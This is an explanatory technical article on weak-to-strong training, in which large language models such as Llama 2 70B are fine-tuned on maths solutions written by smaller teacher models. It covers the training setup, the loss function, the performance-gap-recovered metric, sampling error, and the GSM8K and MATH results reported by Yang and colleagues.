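# Fine-tuning strong language models on mathematical solutions written by weaker models

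## The training setup and how its results are measured

In weak-to-strong training, researchers fine-tune a capable language model on examples written by a less capable one. A language model is a program that learns to continue text, and fine-tuning trains it further on a narrow set of examples. For mathematics, a small model (the weak teacher) works through a set of problems, writing out its steps before each final answer, a format called chain of thought. A larger model (the strong student) then learns from those solutions, including the wrong ones. Researchers measure whether the student becomes more accurate than its teacher, and how close it comes to the accuracy of an identical model trained on correct solutions.

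Interest in this setup comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers steer today's models largely through human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and further training makes the model produce more of the kinds they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, considered what happens when they can't, for example when a model writes a million lines of very complicated code, more than any person could reliably check for safety or for fidelity to the request. Since no such model existed, the OpenAI team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman system. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could measure how well the supervision worked.

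A large model picks up many abilities during pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text. The hope behind the experiment is that the teacher's imperfect examples might be enough to elicit those abilities, that is, to get the model to use them, without teaching it anything new.

Burns and colleagues tried this with models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, recast as yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles in which the model had to name the best next move. The third was reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Students beat their teachers in nearly every pairing. On the language benchmarks, the largest students often closed more than half of the gap between the teacher's score and that of the same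 student model trained on true labels. On chess, the share of the gap closed ranged from near zero with the smallest teachers to above 40% where teacher and student were close in size. On reward modelling, it was usually about 10%.

It seems odd that a student could beat its teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) illustrates the puzzle with the example of a student that scores 60%, learns from a teacher that scores 70%, and finishes at 75%. The "strong" model here is the one with more unused ability, and it may well score below its teacher before training.

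Burns and colleagues give two reasons why using small models to stand in for human supervisors may make the problem too easy. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, whereas pretraining doesn't specifically prepare a large model to reproduce a small model's mistakes. Copying the supervisor could therefore be a greater danger when the supervisors are human. Second, pretraining text contains a good deal of human-level work on the tasks being tested, and abilities demonstrated in that text may be easier to elicit than superhuman ones that appear in no text. This second concern also applies to the maths experiments, because worked school mathematics is common on the web.

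### From labels to written solutions

Burns and colleagues left complicated generative tasks to future work. Their chess models produced text, but only a single move. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) applies the setup to mathematical solutions, with several changes.

Mathematical solutions have no fixed set of labels. For a yes-or-no question, the teacher's output is a single probability, which training methods can exploit. In the 2023 experiments on language benchmarks, the most successful technique was an auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student on a blend of the teacher's label and the student's own current prediction, rounded to yes or no. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share of the gap closed from about 25% to nearly 80%. Yang and colleagues point out that the method does not extend naturally to open-ended text, where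 there is no short list of options to blend or round.

Guessing also earns a much lower score on maths problems than on yes-or-no questions. Burns and colleagues balanced their yes-or-no tests so that random answers score 50%, which makes a teacher at 60% only ten points better than chance. A maths problem can have any number or expression as its answer, so a guesser scores close to zero and even a teacher at 15% has shown some skill.

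Each step in a written solution also builds on the ones before it, so an early mistake can make the answer wrong even if the later steps are done correctly. In a typical failure that Yang and colleagues print, John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, who has ten. The weak teacher overlooked the word "twice", added 10 and 5, and answered 15 instead of 25. A solution can also reach the right answer through a faulty step. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, check a set of Llama 2 7B's solutions that they had already selected as likely to be correct. About 90% had the right final answer, but only about 73% were free of errors along the way. Unlike a yes-or-no label, a written solution can be partly right, so a student may learn something useful from one whose answer is wrong, or a bad habit from one whose answer is right.

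### The procedure

The standard experiment runs as follows.

1. Researchers give the teacher some skill by fine-tuning the small model on problems with gold solutions, that is, reference solutions from the dataset that they take to be correct.
2. The teacher solves problems from a separate part of the training data. If it had already studied the gold solutions to these problems, it might repeat them from memory, and its output would look better than its real skill.
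3. Researchers fine-tune the student on what the teacher wrote. When they use every solution and make no attempt to sort right from wrong, this is full weak fine-tuning, the baseline for any more elaborate method.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the student on the gold solutions to the same problems.
5. They test all three models on problems that none of them has trained on. The teacher's accuracy is the weak floor. The accuracy of the copy from step 4 is the strong ceiling.

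Following Burns and colleagues, Yang and colleagues randomly split the original training set into two equal halves. The teacher learns from the questions and gold solutions in one half. The student learns from the questions in the other half, paired with solutions the teacher writes. Some experiments skip training the teacher on gold solutions because their teachers have already had general training in following instructions.

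Steps 3 and 4 use the same starting model and the same questions, so the two students differ mainly in the source of their solutions. Solutions from a dataset and solutions from a model can differ in length and style as well as correctness, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of correctness. Burns and colleagues meant the ceiling to represent the strong model applying its full capabilities to the task. The procedure does not guarantee that no student could do better, although the name suggests it.

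The test scores only final answers, so a student model that reaches the correct answer of 25 roommates through two errors that cancel out gets the same credit as one that reasons correctly.

### The fine-tuning loss

Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Let *x* be the problem and *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ, …, *y*_T the tokens of the teacher's solution. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's internal parameters, θ, to lower the following quantity, summed or averaged over all the solutions in the training set:

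$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term in the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the problem and the teacher's preceding tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, one with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most at the tokens to which it gave low probability.

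The loss formula does not include the correct answer. In the roommates example, suppose the student, before fine-tuning, would very probably begin by doubling Bob's ten, and gives the teacher's opening token a probability of only 0.01. That token adds 4.6 to the loss, and training pushes the student towards the teacher's mistake. Later tokens do this more subtly, because the formula conditions them on the teacher's earlier text, including its errors.

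With a large enough supply of solutions, the average loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. Such a student would write the same solutions as its teacher with the same frequency, including the mistakes. If both models generated their test answers under the same settings, the student's expected score would therefore be the teacher's score, the weak floor. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the 2023 language experiments with openly available models, concludes that the student can improve on the teacher only if it does not become too good at lowering this loss.

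### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues proposed a single figure for how far a student gets, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak floor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak floor}}$$

A student that matches its teacher's accuracy scores 0, and one that matches the accuracy of the copy trained on gold solutions scores 1, or 100%. Some invented accuracies illustrate the ratio.

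| Weak floor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| 40% | 36% | 80% | −10% |
| 40% | 84% | 80% | 110% |
| 76% | 78% | 80% | 50% |
| 76% | 74% | 80% | −50% |
| 76% | 82% | 80% | 150% |

A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would belong in the second row. Burns and colleagues came close to producing one on their language benchmarks by adding the teacher's label to every prompt, which made copying trivial. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Their ordinary students copied the teacher only partly. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as the student began to learn the teacher's errors. Larger students reproduced those errors less often than smaller ones. These results all come from tasks with short answers,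 and experiments are needed to show whether they carry over to long solutions.

A negative PGR means that the student scored below its teacher. This happened in one experiment in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The teacher, GPT-2, scored 64.91%, the ceiling was 89.91%, and a student trained with the confidence loss scored 62.22%. The student was 2.69 points below the teacher, and the gap between teacher and ceiling was 25 points, so the PGR was about −11%. A PGR above 100% means that the student beat the copy trained on gold solutions.

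In the last three rows of the table, the floor and the ceiling are only four points apart, so a student whose score rises eight points, from 74% to 82%, goes from a PGR of −50% to 150%. With a gap of forty points, the same change would raise the PGR by twenty percentage points. EleutherAI set aside four of the 25 datasets it trained on because the teacher, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 out of 1, which left almost no gap to recover. If the ceiling is below the floor, a lower student score produces a higher PGR. For example, with a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 55%, a student at 50% has the lowest score of the three models but gets a PGR of 200%.

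Even when the gap is wide, a better teacher can produce a better student but a lower PGR, because the ratio is relative to the teacher's accuracy. Suppose the ceiling is 80%. A teacher at 40% whose student reaches 60% has a PGR of 50%, while a teacher at 60% whose student reaches 68% has a PGR of 40%. Yang and colleagues report their main results as plain accuracy because they found that differences in PGR between teachers gave no meaningful insight.

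The formula also omits the student's performance before training. Suppose the student in the first row of the table could already solve 65% of the test problems with few-shot prompting (a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to the model). Its PGR would still be 50%, even though training had lowered its score by five percentage points. Burns and colleagues saw this in chess, where some students with much weaker teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. A positive PGR means that the student beat its teacher, but attributing the improvement to training also requires the untrained student's score.

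### Test sets and sampling error

Most of the maths experiments use one or both of two public datasets from 2021. One of them, GSM8K, has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, all grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. Yang and colleagues split the training problems in half and added similar problems to each half until it held 7,000.

MATH is harder, with problems taken from mathematics competitions and rated from 1 to 5 in difficulty. Yang and colleagues tested on a subset of 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues had used in 2023, and divided the remaining 12,000 equally between teacher and student. The subset has more problems at each successive level, with 43 at level 1, 90 at level 2, 105 at level 3, 128 at level 4 and 134 at level 5.

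The size of the test set limits how much a score can mean. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* test problems correctly, and the problems are a random sample of their kind, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The true accuracy is within about two standard errors of the measured accuracy roughly 95% of the time, although this rule is less reliable for small tests and for scores near 0 or 100%. The following standard errors, in percentage points, are for GSM8K (1,319 problems), the MATH subset (500) and a small competition test (40).

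| Measured accuracy | 1,319 problems | 500 problems | 40 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 7.9 |

On a test of 40 problems, each problem is worth 2.5 points, and a model that scores 50% could plausibly have a true accuracy from about 34% to 66%. Scores on single levels of the MATH subset are not much more precise. Level 1 has 43 problems, so its standard error is 7.6 points at an accuracy of 50%.

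Comparing two models requires more care than reading a single score, because both scores have errors. If two models each score near 50% on the 500-problem subset and their successes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 percentage points. In practice, both models answer the same problems and tend to fail on the same hard ones, which usually makes the standard error smaller. Calculating how much smaller requires each model's result on every problem.

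All of these errors carry over into the PGR, divided by the gap between floor and ceiling. If a student scores 78% on 500 problems, with a floor of 76% and a ceiling of 80%, its standard error is 1.9 points, and a shift of that size in the student's score alone moves the PGR from 50% to about 4% or 96%. With a floor of 40%, a ceiling of 80% and a student at 60%, a shift of one standard error moves the PGR by only five or six percentage points. The standard error formula accounts only for the choice of test problems, not for variation between training runs, which researchers can estimate only by repeating the training.

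The two datasets have also become less useful as models improve, because strong teachers and strong students get similar scores near the top. By 2024, Yang and colleagues had found in preliminary tests that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, could show most of its ability on both GSM8K and MATH from a few examples in the prompt, and that fine-tuning added little or did harm, so they used a harder test for that model. A gap between floor and ceiling on GSM8K or MATH will be even harder to find for the stronger models that have appeared since.

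## Grade-school problems: Llama 2 70B taught by three smaller models

Yang and colleagues posted the first detailed test of weak-to-strong training on written mathematics in July 2024 and published it that November in the proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The student model was Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had released in July 2023.

The GSM8K results are dated because Llama 2 70B still had difficulty with grade-school problems. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which came out in the same month, reports that its successor, Llama 3 70B, scored 86.9% on MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K, with no worked examples in the prompt. The two tests are not directly comparable, but no version of Llama 2 70B in the 2024 experiment came within ten points of that figure on GSM8K. The experiment is still useful because its comparisons are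 unusually complete. It includes the student's scores without training, after training on correct solutions only, and after training on its own solutions.

### Models and training

The teachers were Google's Gemma 2B, Meta's Llama 2 7B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. The number in each name gives the model's approximate parameter count in billions. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned every parameter of each teacher on one half of the training data. They then trained a separate copy of Llama 2 70B on each teacher's solutions to the 7,000 questions in the other half.

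Retraining all 70 billion parameters of the student would have been expensive, so the researchers used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. As *LoRA* (2021) describes it, the method freezes the pretrained parameters and adds small trainable matrices to each layer of the model. Where a layer multiplies its input by a large matrix *W*, the adapted layer multiplies it by

$$W + BA$$

Only *B* and *A* change during training. If *W* is an 8,000 by 8,000 matrix, it holds 64 million numbers. If *B* is 8,000 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 8,000, together they hold 128,000. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. In the original tests, LoRA models matched or beat fully fine-tuned ones.

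Yang and colleagues used LoRA for all fine-tuning of the student, including the strong ceiling. Each student trained on its 7,000 solutions twice in batches of eight, for a total of 1,750 updates. At test time the models always chose the most probable next token, so each gave one fixed answer to each of the 1,319 test problems.

### Training on every solution

After full weak fine-tuning, all three students scored higher than their teachers.

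| Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Margin over teacher (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 25.17% | 29.04% | 3.87 | 8.27% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.81% | 42.38% | 8.57 | 22.47% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.51% | 61.33% | 1.82 | 14.63% |

The strong ceiling follows from these numbers by arithmetic. Rearranging the formula for PGR gives

$$\text{strong ceiling} = \text{weak floor} + \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak floor}}{\text{PGR}}$$

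For Llama 2 7B, this is 33.81 + 8.57 / 0.2247, or 71.95%. The other two rows give 71.97% and 71.95%, so the same student model scored about 72% when trained on gold solutions.

Better teachers produced better students. From Gemma 2B to Mistral 7B, teacher accuracy rose by 34 points and student accuracy by 32. The student's margin over its teacher was largest for the middle teacher and smallest for the best one. Each student finished fairly close to its teacher, as one would expect from a training loss that rewards imitation. None closed as much as a quarter of the gap to the ceiling, whereas the largest students in the language benchmarks of Burns and colleagues often closed more than half. On the harder MATH problems, the student of Gemma 2B finished below its teacher.

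The smallest of these margins may be due to chance. Mistral 7B's student solved 24 more test problems than its teacher. If the two models' successes were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be 1.9 points, slightly more than the margin. By the same calculation, the margin is a little over two standard errors for Gemma 2B and more than four for Llama 2 7B. The PGR for Mistral 7B is even less certain, because only 12.4 points separate its floor from the ceiling. A shift of one standard error in the student's score alone would move the PGR from about 15% to about 4% or 25%.

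Three teachers are also too few to explain why the margins differ. Llama 2 7B, which produced the largest margin, is the only teacher from the student's own model family. It also differs from the other two in accuracy and pretraining, and any of these differences could have affected the margin.

### The same model without training

Yang and colleagues also tested Llama 2 70B in two ways before training it on any solutions, and the results were very different.

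The first test was zero-shot, so the prompt contained no worked examples. Llama 2 70B solved 12.36% of the problems, or 18.35% when the researchers added the instruction "Let's think step by step". In both cases, they used a second prompt to extract the final answer for scoring. Even the version fine-tuned on Gemma 2B's solutions scored more than ten points above 18.35%.

In the other test, the researchers put four of the teacher's solutions in the prompt ahead of each question. They chose the four at random without checking whether they were correct. Gemma 2B solved about a quarter of the test problems. If it did equally well on the training questions, a random set of four would contain one correct solution on average, and nearly a third of sets would contain none. With four of Gemma 2B's solutions in its prompt, Llama 2 70B scored 56.48%.

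Llama 2 70B scored 29.04% after fine-tuning on all 7,000 of Gemma 2B's solutions. With four solutions in a prompt instead, it scored more than 27 points higher, a difference of 362 test problems and far beyond sampling error. Measured by PGR, the four solutions closed about 67% of the gap between Gemma 2B and the ceiling, while fine-tuning on the whole set closed 8%.

The score of 56.48% is close to the 56.8% on GSM8K reported in *Llama 2* (2023), the paper in which Meta introduced the model. The two measurements may have used different prompts, but four mostly unreliable examples seem to have brought the model to roughly its ordinary level. After training on Gemma 2B's solutions, it scored about half as high.

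The student of Llama 2 7B, at 42.38%, also scored below the prompted model. Only the student of Mistral 7B scored higher, at 61.33% against 56.48%. When the researchers carefully picked the four Gemma 2B solutions used as examples, the prompted model's score rose to 64.06%, above that of Mistral 7B's student. They note that choosing good examples is difficult in this setting, where no gold answers are available, and they leave the problem open.

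Yang and colleagues take the low zero-shot scores as a sign that the model had abilities it was not yet using, and the prompted score supports that reading. The prompted score is also a higher baseline for judging training, because anyone who has the teacher's solutions could easily put a few of them in a prompt. Full weak fine-tuning with the two weaker teachers left the model below that baseline.

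### Removing the wrong solutions

Wrong teacher solutions probably hurt the student. To measure how much, Yang and colleagues trained it on only the teacher solutions that reached the correct final answer. This requires gold answers, which the setup assumes nobody has, so they used it only for analysis.

Student accuracy rose from 29.04% to 46.40% with Gemma 2B, from 42.38% to 54.21% with Llama 2 7B, and from 61.33% to 67.55% with Mistral 7B. The gain was largest with Gemma 2B, the teacher that made the most mistakes, even though the filter left far fewer solutions to train on. If the teachers did as well on the training questions as on the test, the filter kept about 1,800 of Gemma 2B's 7,000 solutions, 2,400 of Llama 2 7B's and 4,200 of Mistral 7B's.

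The smaller set may itself have helped. Two passes through 1,800 solutions take about 450 updates instead of 1,750, so the student had less opportunity to drift towards Gemma 2B's way of writing. Training on a random 1,800 of the teacher's solutions would show how much of the gain comes from the smaller set, but the GSM8K results include no such run.

Even when trained only on solutions with correct final answers, Gemma 2B's student scored ten points below the model with four examples in its prompt, and more than 25 points below the ceiling. The ceiling model also trained on solutions with correct final answers, but it had all 7,000, covering hard problems as well as the easier ones Gemma 2B could solve. Some of Gemma 2B's solutions probably also reached the right answer through faulty steps.

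### Keeping the answers on which teacher and student agree

Yang and colleagues propose using the student's own answers in place of the gold answers. The untrained student answers all 7,000 training questions with four of the teacher's solutions in its prompt. The researchers then keep only the questions on which its final answer matches the teacher's. Since a maths problem can have any number as its answer, two models working from different information are unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance.

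Most of the answers that passed the filter were correct. Gemma 2B solved only about 25% of the test problems, but 87.97% of its answers that passed the filter were right. For Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the shares were 89.82% and 92.38%. The remaining errors are cases in which both models gave the same wrong answer, for instance because they misread the question in the same way. Comparing their answers cannot catch these mistakes.

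Every question that passes the filter has two solutions, one by the teacher and one by the student. Yang and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on each kind. They also trained copies on all the student's solutions, unfiltered, and on only those with correct final answers. The results, in per cent, are as follows.

| Solutions used for training | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
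| Teacher's, all | 29.04 | 42.38 | 61.33 |
| Teacher's, correct final answer | 46.40 | 54.21 | 67.55 |
| Teacher's, agreement filter | 42.91 | 53.68 | 65.96 |
| Student's own, all | 58.61 | 59.14 | 62.32 |
| Student's own, correct final answer | 63.86 | 64.29 | 66.64 |
| Student's own, agreement filter | 59.21 | 61.71 | 65.43 |

The agreement filter on the teacher's solutions achieved 80% of the gain possible with gold answers when Gemma 2B was the teacher, 96% with Llama 2 7B and 74% with Mistral 7B. It used only the two models' answers.

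The two rows for the agreement filter use the same questions and the same final answers, right or wrong, and differ only in the written steps. With Gemma 2B as teacher, training on Gemma 2B's steps gave 42.91%, and training on the student's own steps gave 59.21%. Errors in the steps can hardly explain this 16-point gap, because GPT-4o judged 73.1% of a sample of Gemma 2B's solutions and 73.8% of a sample of the student's to be free of errors. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model learns more effectively from text that resembles its own output. Whatever the cause, Gemma 2B's solutions were poor training material even when their answers were right. The gap was eight points with Llama 2 7B as teacher, and it disappeared with Mistral 7B.

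The agreement filter helped less when the student trained on its own solutions than when it trained on the teacher's. With Gemma 2B as teacher, the filter raised the score from 58.61% to 59.21%, or eight test problems, and with the other two teachers it added about three points. Having the student write the solutions accounted for most of the improvement over full weak fine-tuning with the two weaker teachers, but it added only about one point with Mistral 7B, where most of the improvement came from the filter.

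Another group arrived at much the same procedure independently. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, also show the strong model a few of the weak model's answers, have it answer the training questions afresh, and then fine-tune it on the new answers. They support the idea with a simplified mathematical model, in which a linear regression takes the place of a language model. Both the teacher and the original student are biased, in the sense that their answers are off target even on average. Fine-tuning fits the teacher's answers while a pull of strength *η* holds the student near its starting point. In that model, the expected error after fine-tuning is at least

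$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2 \varepsilon_{\text{teacher}}^2 + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2 \varepsilon_{\text{student}}^2$$

plus a further term that is never negative. Here *ε*² is the squared bias of each model. With *η* at zero, the student takes on the teacher's whole error. As *η* grows, the student keeps more and more of its original error. No value of *η* removes both.

Having the student write new answers avoids this trade-off, provided the student already has the latent ability to answer well. The teacher's examples then only have to show what kind of answer is wanted, and the student supplies the content. Somerstep and colleagues report that their procedure also worked on the solutions that Yang and colleagues had collected. Because a linear regression is very different from a language model writing out arithmetic, the formula is better read as an illustration than as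 a prediction of the GSM8K scores. It does fit the pattern in the table, where a student scores near a poor teacher when trained on that teacher's text but not when trained on its own.

### The best scores

Yang and colleagues then repeated the process. The copy trained on the teacher's filtered solutions and the copy trained on the student's each solved the training questions again, this time without examples. The researchers kept the questions on which the two copies agreed, then trained one final model on the first copy's solutions, one on the second copy's, and one on both sets.

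| Teacher | Full weak fine-tuning | Best score with the agreement filter | Solutions behind the best score | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 29.04% | 60.12% | Student's | 74.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.38% | 63.76% | Student's | 78.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.33% | 68.39% | Both | 71.4% |

(Yang and colleagues print a PGR of 75.71% for Gemma 2B. The accuracies and a ceiling of 71.95% give 74.71%, so the printed figure is probably a misprint.)

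With Gemma 2B as teacher, the method scores 31 points higher than full weak fine-tuning, but less than four points higher than the untrained model with four of Gemma 2B's solutions in its prompt. The best score is about four points lower than the untrained model reached with carefully chosen examples. When the researchers used those better examples to generate the training solutions, filtering and fine-tuning raised the score from 64.06% to 64.75%, which is well within sampling error. For the weakest teacher, then, the method mainly trained the model to do without a good prompt what it could already do with one. The scores are also the best among several versions of each student, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

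### Learning from the teacher's mistakes

The agreement filter discards most of a weak teacher's output. In a final stage, Yang and colleagues use the discarded solutions for preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of solutions to the same problem and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.

They started from the model trained on both sets of solutions. Although it was not always the most accurate, it produced more varied solutions and solved more problems within ten attempts than the alternatives did. With Gemma 2B as teacher, it solved 56.03% of problems in a single attempt and 85.14% within ten.

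For each training question, this model wrote ten solutions. If at least six had the same final answer, the researchers treated that answer as correct. They paired the teacher's solution with one of the model's. If the teacher's solution reached the majority answer, it became the preferred one and was paired with a model solution that reached a different answer. Otherwise, the teacher's solution became the one to avoid. In the roommates problem, for example, the model learned to prefer its own solutions, which reach 25, to the teacher's, which doesn't account for the word "twice".

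With the better of two preference methods for each teacher, Llama 2 70B's accuracy rose from 56.03% to 64.52% when the teacher was Gemma 2B, from 62.62% to 68.16% with Llama 2 7B, and from 68.39% to 72.18% with Mistral 7B. The last score matches the ceiling of about 72%.

The researchers also tested whether the teacher's solutions helped at this stage. With Llama 2 7B as teacher, they built the pairs entirely from the student's own solutions, and accuracy fell from 62.62% to 62.40%. When the pairs included the teacher's solutions, the same preference method raised accuracy from 62.62% to 66.19%. This is one comparison with one teacher, but it suggests that even wrong solutions can help a student when it is trained to avoid them.

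## Competition problems: Llama 2 70B on MATH and Llama 3 70B on OlympicArena

On GSM8K, each student outperformed its teacher, but the results on MATH were less clear. Yang and colleagues kept the same student model, Llama 2 70B, and the same three teachers. Each half of the training data had 6,000 competition problems, and the test set had 500. They trained the student for three epochs on each teacher's 6,000 solutions.

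| Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student with four teacher solutions in its prompt | Student after full weak fine-tuning | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.4% | 11.4% | 5.8% | 10.45% |
| Gemma 2B | 11.6% | 12.6% | 10.0% | −25.81% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.6% | 11.8% | 14.4% | 19.05% |

The strong ceiling was 17.8%, so the student failed most of these problems even after training on 6,000 gold solutions. The PGR figures are consistent with that ceiling. For Gemma 2B, 11.6 + (10.0 − 11.6) / (−0.2581) = 17.8, and the result is the same for the other two rows.

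### Did full weak fine-tuning fail?

Yang and colleagues conclude from the Gemma 2B result that full weak fine-tuning is inadequate for difficult reasoning. Gemma 2B solved 58 of the 500 test problems and its student solved 50, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. If the two models' successes were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.0 points, larger than the difference itself.

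The true standard error is probably smaller, because both models answered the same problems. Even so, the eight-problem difference would reach two standard errors only if the models' results differed on at most 16 problems. That would require the student to solve at least 46 of the 58 problems its teacher solved, and no more than four others.

The other two students lead their teachers by margins just as small, seven problems with Llama 2 7B and four with Mistral 7B. In total, the three students gave 151 correct answers and their teachers 148. Full weak fine-tuning left the students about level with their teachers, and the sign of the PGR is mostly noise. Mistral 7B's student is also only 17 problems below the ceiling, about one and a half standard errors, so its score is hard to distinguish from either its teacher's score or the ceiling.

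The Llama 2 7B row is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion, even though its PGR is positive. The untrained student scored 11.4% with four of that teacher's solutions in its prompt, but only 5.8% after fine-tuning on all 6,000, a loss of 28 problems, or more than three standard errors. The fine-tuned student did no better than the untrained model with no examples, which scored 6.4%, or 7.2% when instructed to think step by step. With the other two teachers, the difference between prompting and fine-tuning is within sampling error.

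### Training on mostly wrong solutions

The accuracy of the solutions largely explains these scores. Only 644 of Gemma 2B's 6,000 solutions and 861 of Mistral 7B's reached the correct final answer. If Llama 2 7B did as well on the training problems as on the test, it got about 260 right. The student therefore trained mostly on solutions with wrong final answers.

As on GSM8K, Yang and colleagues used the gold answers to pick out the correct solutions and trained a separate copy of the student on those alone.

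| Teacher | All 6,000 solutions | Correct final answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 10.0% | 15.6% (644 solutions) |
| Mistral 7B | 14.4% | 16.6% (861 solutions) |

Removing nine-tenths of Gemma 2B's solutions raised the student's score by 28 problems, more than two and a half standard errors. With Mistral 7B's solutions, the gain was 11 problems, about one standard error.

Both of these students scored nearly as high as the copies trained on gold solutions. The one trained on 644 solutions from Gemma 2B finished 11 problems behind the copy trained on 6,000 gold solutions, a gap too small to be reliable on a 500-problem test. On GSM8K, Gemma 2B's student fell more than 25 points short in the same comparison. One possible reason for the difference is that Llama 2 70B gained little new ability from the gold solutions to competition problems, so a few hundred correct examples were nearly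 as useful. The scores alone can't confirm this.

As on GSM8K, the smaller training sets also meant far fewer updates, about 240 for the 644 solutions compared with 2,250 for all 6,000, and the shorter training alone might have helped. On MATH, the agreement filter provides a rough check on that explanation.

### The agreement filter on harder problems

On MATH, the prompted student gave the same final answer as its teacher on only 448 of the 6,000 problems when the teacher was Gemma 2B, and on 584 when it was Mistral 7B. Yang and colleagues found these sets too small to train on effectively, so they added randomly chosen problems on which the two models disagreed, for a total of 1,000 with Gemma 2B and 2,000 with Mistral 7B.

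Agreement was a much weaker sign of correctness than on GSM8K, where about nine in ten of the teachers' answers that passed the filter were right. With Llama 2 7B, the share on MATH was 46%. For the other two teachers, Yang and colleagues report the share only for the enlarged sets, but arithmetic gives an estimate for the original ones. In Gemma 2B's enlarged set, 304 of the 1,000 answers were correct. Let *x* be the number of correct answers among the 448 that passed the filter. The other 644 − *x* correct answers are spread over the 5,552 problems that failed it, and the researchers drew 552 of those at random, so

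$$x + \frac{552}{5552}(644 - x) \approx 304$$

This gives an *x* of about 266, or 59% of the 448. The same calculation for Mistral 7B gives about 63%.

The 448 agreed solutions were fewer and less accurate than the 644 correct ones. Training on them gave 11.0%, against 15.6% for the correct ones. If removing wrong solutions helped only because it meant less training, the smaller set should have done at least as well. For Mistral 7B, the 584 agreed solutions gave 12.4% and the 861 correct ones 16.6%. Each difference is about two standard errors, so correctness probably accounts for a good part of the gain.

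As before, the researchers trained copies of the student on the teacher's solutions to the chosen problems, on the student's own solutions, and on both.

| Training problems | Teacher's solutions | Student's own | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, agreed | 10.8% | 11.8% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 2B, 448 agreed | 11.0% | 11.4% | 13.2% |
| Gemma 2B, enlarged to 1,000 | 10.8% | 15.6% | 14.2% |
| Mistral 7B, 584 agreed | 12.4% | 15.6% | 14.2% |
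| Mistral 7B, enlarged to 2,000 | 14.8% | 13.6% | 14.8% |

Most of the added problems had wrong answers. With Gemma 2B as teacher, adding them raised the score of the copy trained on its own solutions from 11.4% to 15.6%. With Mistral 7B as teacher, adding them lowered the corresponding score from 15.6% to 13.6%. There is no obvious reason for bad data to help in one case and hurt in the other, and chance may account for much of both changes.

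Yang and colleagues' best reported scores are 14.0%, 15.6% and 14.8%, for PGRs of 72%, 65% and 29%. The first two are well above full weak fine-tuning. But the gains over putting four of the teacher's solutions in the prompt are only 13 to 15 problems. Each gain is between 1 and 1.5 standard errors and comes from the best of three copies.

These students solved many more problems when they had ten attempts at each. The gold-trained copy solved 43.4% of the test this way, and the copies trained on both sets of solutions solved 33.6% with Llama 2 7B as teacher, 38.4% with Gemma 2B and 39.6% with Mistral 7B. A student that finds the right answer once in ten attempts still has to learn to make it the most likely answer. An appendix table in the paper swaps the MATH scores for Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, so the figures here follow the main chart, which matches the published PGRs.

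### Preference optimisation

For the preference stage, Yang and colleagues paired preferred and rejected solutions as they had on GSM8K, using the student's majority answer in place of the correct one. They again started from the copies trained on both sets of solutions, and tried both DPO (direct preference optimisation) and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation).

| Teacher | Before | After DPO | After ORPO |
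|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.0% | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 2B | 14.2% | 11.6% | 16.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.8% | 13.4% | 17.0% |

On GSM8K, both methods helped with every teacher. On MATH, DPO lowered every score, while ORPO raised every score. The researchers note that harder problems make the student's judgement less reliable, which introduces mistakes into the pairs. But those mistakes affected both methods, so they can't explain why the results went in opposite directions.

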